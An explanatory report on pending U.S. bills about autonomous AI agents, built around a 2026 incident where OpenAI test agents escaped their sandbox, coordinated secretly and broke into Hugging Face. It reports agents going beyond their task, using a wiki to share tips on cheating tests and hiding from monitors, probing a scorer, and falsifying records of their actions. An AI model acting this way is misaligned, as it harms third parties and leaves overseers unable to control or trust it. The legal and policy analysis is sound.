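# Federal bills on autonomous AI agents: what they would require and why none has become law

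## What led Congress to write bills about AI agents?

In 2025 and 2026, members of the U.S. Congress proposed several bills to regulate AI agents and the powerful models behind them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and then acts on other computer systems with little or no human direction at each step. Much of this activity followed a July 2026 incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

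An agent and a chatbot can run on the same model, but an agent's model is connected to ordinary software that carries out the steps it proposes. The software returns the result of each step to the model, which then proposes the next one. If an airline cancels a flight, a chatbot can list later flights or draft a complaint. An agent with access to the traveller's email, calendar and credit card can log in to the airline's site, choose another flight, pay the difference and move the next morning's meetings. A traveller may notice a wrong departure time in a chatbot's answer before booking, but an agent that makes the same mistake can buy the wrong ticket before the traveller sees the error.

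A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The bills identify these models by computing power, cost, the developer's revenue or what the model can do. Politicians and journalists use "rogue agent" to mean an agent that takes harmful actions its developer or operator (whoever puts the agent to work) did not intend. The legal definitions differ from bill to bill, and the next section compares them.

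### The Hugging Face incident

Developers test a frontier model's hacking ability before release to learn what safeguards it needs. They run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from real systems. OpenAI's test in July 2026 was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof of success. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that keep its products from high-risk hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and an internal research model took part in the break-in. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release, did most of the damage.

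The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal software service they could all reach. The agents were supposed to work alone. By 26 May some had also reached the open internet from inside the sandbox. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the managers who later ran the security response did not see their importance. OpenAI's longer technical report describes another missed chance on 27 June, when an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

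On 8 July agents again got past the sandbox's controls and onto the internet, and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they took less than 13 hours to go from initial access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

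Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described an attack by an autonomous agent system "end to end" and wrote that it did not know which model was behind it. It had already reported the attack to the police. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in this account, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert flagged a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the investigation found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July, eight days after the breach had ended.

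OpenAI said in July that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a different explanation. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI had let its researchers read the agents' transcripts. They found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

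### How many agents, how many actions

Press figures for the incident vary widely, partly because they count different things. METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, put the number launched at about 10,000 when he spoke at a Senate hearing on 30 September. METR's written report is probably the safer source for that figure. The two accounts agree on the 1,200 and the 700.

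Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reported that its log of the attacker's activity held more than 17,000 events, although it also wrote of "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the same announcement. Those events are steps in the attack, whereas METR's figure of 70,000 counts notes that agents left for one another on OpenAI's side, so the two numbers measure different things.

Some early coverage had assumed that only one or two agents were involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gave newspaper readers the corrected number, but described the attack as lasting six days. METR's record of the message board covers six days, from 8 to 13 July, but the attack didn't begin until the 11th.

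All these counts of agents rest on material that OpenAI chose to provide. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information before publication, though METR wrote that no removal mattered to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. A letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published, complains that the company dictated the terms of the audit and released data on only a single week. The numbers are good for that week, but they are little help in estimating how often such incidents happen.

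### Anthropic's disclosure and the German wiki

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had got into real systems, which belonged to three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that ran the test environment. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open.

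In the most serious case, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real site in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Each case involved a different model, and the models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then returned to the view that everything was a simulation. The newest, an internal test model, stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

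Press accounts have treated the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as alike. Rozen (2026), in the Reuters article *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, wrote that both companies' agents "had broken out of their environments". OpenAI's agents did defeat a barrier, but Anthropic's models used a connection that had been left open, although their instructions described it as closed. The distinction matters for legislation because a rule about containing models that try to escape would do little about a contractor who leaves a connection on. Anthropic drew this distinction and it suits the company, but the facts Anthropic published support it, with the partial exception of Opus 4.7.

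OpenAI had reported another case a day before its Hugging Face statement, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI paused the model.

In early September, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language site about programming, as a message board for tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, put the number of edits by agents at more than 15,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the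 previous decade. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

The DseWiki episode was much milder than the break-in at Hugging Face, because anyone may edit the wiki. Members of Congress were angry that OpenAI had stayed silent about it. The company confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it, and no American law had required it to say anything. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, wrote that he and Greg Casar of Texas had asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. According to Nolan, OpenAI said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents. The company promised to publish its own framework.

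At a hearing on 30 September with "Rogue AI" in its title, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems, told senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and had rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A human attacker was using the AI as a tool, and nothing in Gaudette's account, as Liu reported it, suggests that the system departed from what the attacker wanted. The debate in Congress often mixes this kind of misuse with the problem of AI systems that depart from what their users want.

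### An AI out of control, or careless testing?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, used the same phrase before the Senate. Much in the transcripts supports this reading. The agents found a way to talk to each other, though nobody had given them one. Several wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained at least one successful falsification, always on a small scale. Other agents read the message board and declined to take part, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

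Security professionals tended to see a more familiar problem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended isolating whatever runs code and watching the credentials machines use, lessons that "are older than the headline." On this view, the intruder used known techniques at a new speed.

Much of the evidence for carelessness comes from OpenAI itself. The company had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident and that may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI ran thousands of copies of an unusually persistent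 model on the tests without watching them closely.

Carelessness explains how the agents got the opportunity to attack a third party, but it explains less well why they did so, since no one had asked them to. Even so, the carelessness and the agents' conduct are hard to separate, because the conduct depended heavily on a set-up that people chose. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Carelessness is the better explanation for Anthropic's three cases, though it does not excuse a model that recognised a real company and went on attacking it.

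Legislators who fear the first danger will want a power to stop a model, and perhaps a test that the model must pass before release, while those who mainly see sloppy engineering will want security standards and incident reports. Congress has proposed all of these measures.

### From the incidents to the bills

The first response came two days later, on 23 July, with a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, and 22 wrote to Anthropic, to ask about the companies' safety controls. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 3 September that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, were introducing a bill on security standards for agents.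 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promised a bill on liability at the 30 September hearing, which he chaired. His stance put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

That split remained when a House subcommittee met on 2 December. Democrats talked of investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). White also got the impression that members thought existing law might be enough (*US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

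Neither a hearing nor the introduction of a bill changes the law. A bill introduced in the House or Senate receives a number (H.R. for the House, S. for the Senate) and goes to a committee. The committee's leaders decide whether to take it up, and most bills go no further. If they do, members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but in the Senate opponents can usually block one unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Sponsors of small bills often try to skip some of these steps by attaching their text to a large bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Either way, a bill lapses if it has not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress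 in which it was introduced. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor who wants to try again after that must reintroduce the bill under a new number, and the committee work starts over.

Two of the proposals are older than the July incident. Both date from September 2025, and Hawley had a hand in each. A further proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have licensed outside bodies assess how a developer handles catastrophic risk. The other main bills are these:

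| Bill | Chamber and sponsors | Date | Core duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senate: Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Developers would put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release | Not law |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Senate: Dick Durbin (D), Josh Hawley (R) | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Developers, and in some cases operators, would answer in court for harm from defective AI systems | Not law |
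| "Kill switch" bill | House | Made public 23 July 2026 | The government could shut down or restrict risky models | Not law |
| Agent security bill | House: Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Made public 3 September 2026 | Companies would follow new security standards for AI agents | Not law |
| Agent liability bill | Senate: Josh Hawley (R) | Announced 30 September 2026 | Technology companies would be liable for attacks by AI agents | Not law |

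## How do the bills define an agent and a loss of control?

Some of the bills define an AI agent and attach duties to whoever builds or deploys it. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act instead cover the largest AI models, measured by the computing behind them, and list the kinds of misbehaviour that count as a loss of control. One bill can therefore cover an accident that another does not. The Kill Switch Act may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, although its sponsors announced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident.

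### Definitions of an agent

The plainest definition is in an amendment to the annual defence bill that Gottheimer proposed in June 2026, a month before the break-in. It defines an AI agent as software that uses an AI model to perceive, plan or decide, and that also interacts autonomously on someone's behalf. This excludes a chatbot that only answers questions and a script that pays the rent each month without using an AI model. The definition covers agents that run on models of any size, from a small free model to GPT-5.6 Sol.

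The requirement that an agent act for somebody is hard to apply to the events that alarmed Congress. OpenAI launched its agents to take a test, and nobody asked them to attack another company, so a defence lawyer could argue that they were acting for no one once the attack began. It makes more sense to ask who put the software to work, and on that view they were OpenAI's agents throughout.

Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their own bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 9 September. The announcement by Congressman Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), describes standards that NIST, the government's technical standards agency, would write for finding, identifying and controlling agents. It does not define an agent, so it is unclear whether the bill keeps the June wording. Palo Alto Networks, a security company quoted in support, calls the bill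 the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", presumably an earlier title, which suggests that the sponsors reworked an existing text. The definition matters because the standards would have organisations keep an inventory of every agent on their systems, and a company would need to know whether to include the assistant that drafts replies in its email program.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) with consumers in mind. It would require large online platforms to give access to "custodial user agents", software that shops, books travel or manages accounts for a person. The definition in Warner's June discussion draft, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), requires the user to have "expressly authorized" the software to deal with a large platform "on that user's behalf", and to do so in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".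 OpenAI's test agents had no such user, so they would fall outside this definition.

"Scope-limited" must describe the permission that the user gave, not how the software behaves. Otherwise, an agent that ignored its instructions would stop being a custodial user agent just when the user most needed the law's protection. The summary of the draft from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, supports this reading. It lists a duty not to act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and that duty would be useless if the first breach took the agent out of the definition.

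The newest bill is the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it to make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes an "AI agent" as an AI system that can carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI's test agents would easily fit that description, but it is the journalist's, and the bill's own definition may be narrower. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, so the definition of an agent would help determine what counts as a crime.

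### Thresholds for models and companies

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The draft that Lieu's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, ten days before the House recorded the bill's introduction. An online summary of the introduced bill, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, gives the same thresholds as the draft and also limits major incidents to those outside testing, so the draft is probably a fair guide to the introduced bill's wording.

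The draft applies to a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at the going price of cloud computing. Its definition of an AI system includes software that "operates autonomously" by means of AI, so it reaches the agent that a company builds around a model as well as the model. A company has duties only if it is a "covered entity", and for that it must meet three conditions together:

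- It operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it.
- It offers the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The draft requires both of the first two conditions, although PolicyRisk shortens them to "runs or offers". The draft exempts anyone who runs or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

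Hawley and Blumenthal instead set a threshold based on training computation. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, covers an "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The bill has no revenue test. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce.

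The dollar and operations thresholds are close at present, but they will diverge as the price of computing changes. If one of those chips rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $111 million and fall under both bills. If the price of computing halved, the same model would cost about $56 million, and S. 2938 would still cover it but H.R. 9917 would not. H.R. 9917 refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date, so an existing model could lose its coverage as prices fell.

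The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. The bill then sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years.

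| Bill | Threshold for the AI | Threshold for the company | Who could change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917, draft of 13 July) | Computing worth over $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by a yearly rule |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | None | The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to enact its approval |
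| FRONTIER Act (text of 22 July) | Over 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning | "Large": revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | An Under Secretary of Commerce, who could only raise them |

All three bills would fail to cover a model that gains dangerous skills using less computing power than their thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise its threshold, not lower it. H.R. 9917 would also fail to cover a wealthy laboratory that has no product on sale yet.

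Size is also a poor guide to an agent's behaviour because OpenAI's models could be far less prone to attack infrastructure under the public ChatGPT's set-up than under another, even with the same training computation. A size threshold can identify the companies that a regulator should watch, but not whether a particular set-up is careful or reckless.

### What counts as a loss of control

S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things. The first six are acting against its instructions or programming, breaking rules that its designers or operators set, changing its own safety constraints without permission, going beyond its intended scope, pursuing unintended goals, and undermining oversight or a shutdown. The seventh, which is the only one that mentions harm, applies when the system "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to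 be harmful to humanity".

Read literally, S. 2938's definition of loss of control covers an airline's chatbot that grants a refund after the airline told it not to. The definition isn't limited to advanced systems. Its breadth matters less because the bill uses the term mainly to set what a Department of Energy programme would test for, and nobody would have to report the refund. The programme would estimate how likely an advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that also includes threats to critical infrastructure and a risk that adversaries turn the system into a weapon.

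H.R. 9917 needs a tighter definition because a loss of control could lead to a mandatory report and an emergency order from the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its test is whether a covered technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Four examples follow:

- The system disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure.
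- It alters its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The draft defines four kinds of "covered incident": a loss-of-control scenario, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Only the fourth requires a minimum level of harm. It would cover plain errors. If a model misread a pressure gauge and wrecked a refinery, the damage alone could make the event a covered incident, even though the model had no goal of its own.

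The draft defines neither "developer" nor "operator", which matters when a criminal is using the AI system. In the attempted attack on the water utility in Monterrey, the system seems to have done what the attacker wanted. If the attacker counts as its operator, the system was pursuing an intended goal and there was no loss of control. That is probably the right result for a bill about control, and it leaves misuse to the hacking laws.

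Both bills also cover deception. S. 2938 defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. H.R. 9917 refers to the concealment of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. A model that lied to an engineer in conversation would meet the Senate definition, but under the House wording someone would have to show that the engineer was part of a monitoring mechanism. Under either bill, investigators would need evidence of what the system was hiding. For the Hugging Face agents, the best evidence was their written reasoning, which OpenAI held.

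The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" among its critical safety incidents, but its definitions section does not explain the phrase. A developer could take it to mean a model that nobody can switch off, while a regulator might include one that briefly ignored an instruction. The bill defines catastrophic risk more exactly, partly by what an agent might do with "no meaningful human oversight", including a cyberattack or an act that would be theft or murder if a person did it. The risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below those thresholds, so it would have to qualify as a loss of control to count as a critical safety incident.

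### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

If H.R. 9917 had been law in July 2026, and each of OpenAI's two models had taken more than $100 million of computing, the incident would most naturally have counted as a loss-of-control scenario. Nothing in the published accounts suggests deaths, damage on the scale the bill requires, or resistance to a shutdown order. The incident might also count as concealment, since METR found that some agents had falsified records of their actions. But OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests, so that would depend on whether an ordinary activity log counts as a monitoring mechanism.

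OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that its agents were pursuing the goal it had given them, to do well on a test, and that only their methods were unintended. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and the bill's own examples of lost control include methods, such as altering safety restrictions. But an agent's goal could be hard to establish before the bill's deadline for a report. OpenAI's first account of the agents' goal differed from METR's, which appeared more than a month after OpenAI had traced the breach to its agents, when the deadline would already have passed.

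The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. ExploitGym was plainly a structured test, and the agents attacked while it was running. The House draft defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. A sandbox that leaks is arguably not a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft leaves undefined. Courts try not to read any phrase in a statute as redundant, and "in a controlled environment" would be redundant if every structured test had to take place in one. On that principle, a test still counts as "other structured testing" after an agent has escaped from it.

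The word "outside" supports the opposite reading. Hugging Face's production servers were not part of OpenAI's test, so what the agents did there happened outside it, regardless of how one classifies their conduct in the sandbox. Courts also tend to read a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, and here that term describes testing under someone's control. Finally, the exclusion probably exists because testers provoke models into misbehaving to learn from it, and would do so less if they had to report every success to the government. That reason does not apply when the misbehaviour reaches another company's computers.

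The sponsors' intent does not settle the matter. In his office's announcement, Congressman Lieu spoke of a shift to "AI that takes actions" and of systems that "go rogue", and it would be strange if he had meant to leave out the most famous example. But the exclusion was already in the draft of 13 July, the last day of the breach and three days before Hugging Face announced it, so whoever wrote it was almost certainly not thinking of this case. Lieu introduced the bill after OpenAI's admission, apparently with the exclusion intact. He may have thought that the bill covered an escaped test anyway, or perhaps nobody went back to check.

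OpenAI could also argue that it was not a covered entity with respect to the research model that did most of the damage. A covered entity must make "such technology" available to third parties, and OpenAI had never planned to release that model. This argument depends on reading "such technology" as the particular model involved in an incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so it would more easily meet this requirement, but it would still need $500 million of revenue in 2025.

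Because of that last condition, it makes more sense to read "covered entity" as a description of the company than to apply the test to each model. A model that went on sale this year earned nothing last year, so under the model-by-model reading, every new model would escape the bill until at least the following January, when it might already be out of date. On the company reading, OpenAI would qualify through the large models it already sells, and its duties would then extend to any covered technology it has. The draft's definition of "covered technology" supports this reading, since it is based only on the cost of the computing and does not require a release.

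The wider reading seems better on both questions, but a company's lawyers would have reasonable grounds to reject it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the question of unreleased models, because the draft allows yearly changes to the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology". It gives no such power over "covered incident", "loss-of-control scenario" or "red-teaming", so only a court or Congress could resolve the doubt about the testing exclusion. Congress could do so by adding one sentence that limits the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

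As it stands, the exclusion might also make the break-in harder to bring under the bill than a much milder episode, the note that one of OpenAI's agents left for others in May. The agent left that note during a training run, and training is not testing in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's three cases would probably fall outside the bill even without the exclusion. Its models were told to attack a made-up company and went after real systems, which looks more like pursuing an intended goal against the wrong target.

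The Senate's S. 2938 has no exclusion for testing, and several of its seven descriptions fit the Hugging Face agents, which went beyond their intended scope and got round the controls on their sandbox. However, the bill may not cover an unreleased model. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who starts a training run, but only for a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and OpenAI could argue that a research model it never meant to release was not for such use. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit such behavior". ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion would not help OpenAI much.

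### A shopping agent that overspends

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and ends up with a much more expensive room than expected. Gottheimer's June definition clearly covers such an agent. The standards in his September bill, however, are for organisations that want to control agents on their own networks, and would do little to help this user.

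Warner's bill fits this case best, because an agent that books a $900 room for someone who usually pays $200 has probably acted against that person's reasonable expectations. But as the firm points out, the bill does not settle whether the traveller, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider should bear the loss. According to Warner's summary, the draft leaves that kind of problem to the Federal Trade Commission, which would have to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from an agent's "genuine mistake". The bill also does not address an agent that takes over the user's browser and appears to the booking site as the user. It is written for agents that use a separate access point that the platform maintains for them.

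Under H.R. 9917, whether the overspending counts as a loss of control depends on its cause. If the agent misunderstood the word "good", it would not count, because the agent made a mistake while pursuing the intended goal and the hotel bill is far below the $100 million threshold. If the agent removed a spending limit that the user had set, it altered an operating rule without authorisation. Whether that counts depends on whether the user is an "operator", which the draft does not define. On a literal reading, a company the size of OpenAI might have to report the booking to the Department of Homeland Security. S. 2938 would treat both cases as a loss of control, but with no consequence for the booking. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply to either case because it is about hacking.

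### A small firm with a modified open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. A ten-person security firm could download a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, remove its refusals to help with hacking, and sell it as an agent that probes customers' networks. The agent might then break into a company that never hired the firm. Such a modification is realistic. 葉 reports that open-weight models are more vulnerable to techniques for removing safety limits, and that a British security firm, Mindgard, got Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

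H.R. 9917 would probably not apply to anyone in this story. The agent may well be a covered technology, because the draft's test is how much computing went into developing it, regardless of who paid. But the firm does not have $500 million in revenue. The developer that published the model may not run it as a service for anyone, and if it gave the weights away, it may have earned little from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could lower the revenue threshold, but would have to consider both the burden on small businesses and how developers release model weights, and these considerations conflict here.

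S. 2938 would treat the ten-person firm much as it treats OpenAI. The firm has modified an advanced system for commercial use, and if the change is "substantial", which the bill does not define, the firm is a developer and must take part in federal testing. The fine for not taking part starts at $1 million a day, which few small firms could pay, and the bill makes no exception for them. Publishing the original weights would also count as deployment, so the first developer would be covered too. S. 2938 would therefore close the gap in H.R. 9917.

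The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. It counts the operations used to train the original model toward the modified version, so the firm's agent would still run on a frontier model. But some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so the firm would not have to write one. Gottheimer's definition covers the agent regardless of the firm's size. Judging by 葉's account, the Hawley–Murphy bill does too, and the firm might be held responsible under it both as the agent's operator and, because it altered the model, as its developer.

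## What would companies have to report, to whom and how soon?

Four of the bills would make developers report incidents to the federal government, with deadlines ranging from 72 hours to 15 days. The deadline would have mattered little for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role the day after it connected them to the breach. It would have mattered more whether the law covered the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) is the bill most likely to have covered them, but it is also the most likely to send the government more reports than it could handle.

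### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran, the Texas Republican who also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced H.R. 9477 on 25 June, about two weeks before the break-in. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, already included a reporting duty, but Moran thought a separate bill could attract support from both parties and move faster, according to PYMNTS' *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

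Nobody would have to report anything on the day the bill became law. The sponsor's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), first gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary may use "capability or other thresholds", so the bill does not depend on a fixed amount of computing. The developers that the Secretary designates must then report seven kinds of activity:

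- A model's behaviour shows it trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
- Someone steals the model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model seems to be trying to copy them out itself.
- A model has capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure.
- A model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, and the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety.
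- A model could help people without the necessary skills to obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- One of these events was likely and would have posed a serious risk, and only luck or a third party prevented it.
- Anything else happens that Commerce has added to the list by rule.

The developer would have to report within seven days of the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that the activity occurred. Commerce could shorten that period, and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The first report would need to contain only what the developer knows at the time, such as the suspected cause and the safeguard that failed. Supplements would follow as the developer learns more.

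Commerce then has 48 hours to tell Congress about any report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office cites evidence that a model can improve itself as an example of a 48-hour case, but the bill makes no special provision for such evidence. Without immediate danger, Congress might hear about it only after 30 days. A loose cross-reference leaves it unclear whether the 30-day rule applies to first reports or only to supplements.

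"Congress" here means ten people: the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, both chambers' minority leaders and the chairs of six committees. That would leave out the senior minority member of every committee, as well as Representatives Ryan and Casar, who asked OpenAI about other incidents and got no answer.

A developer that failed to report would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence. The Commerce Department could also demand records and compel testimony.

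### The other federal bills

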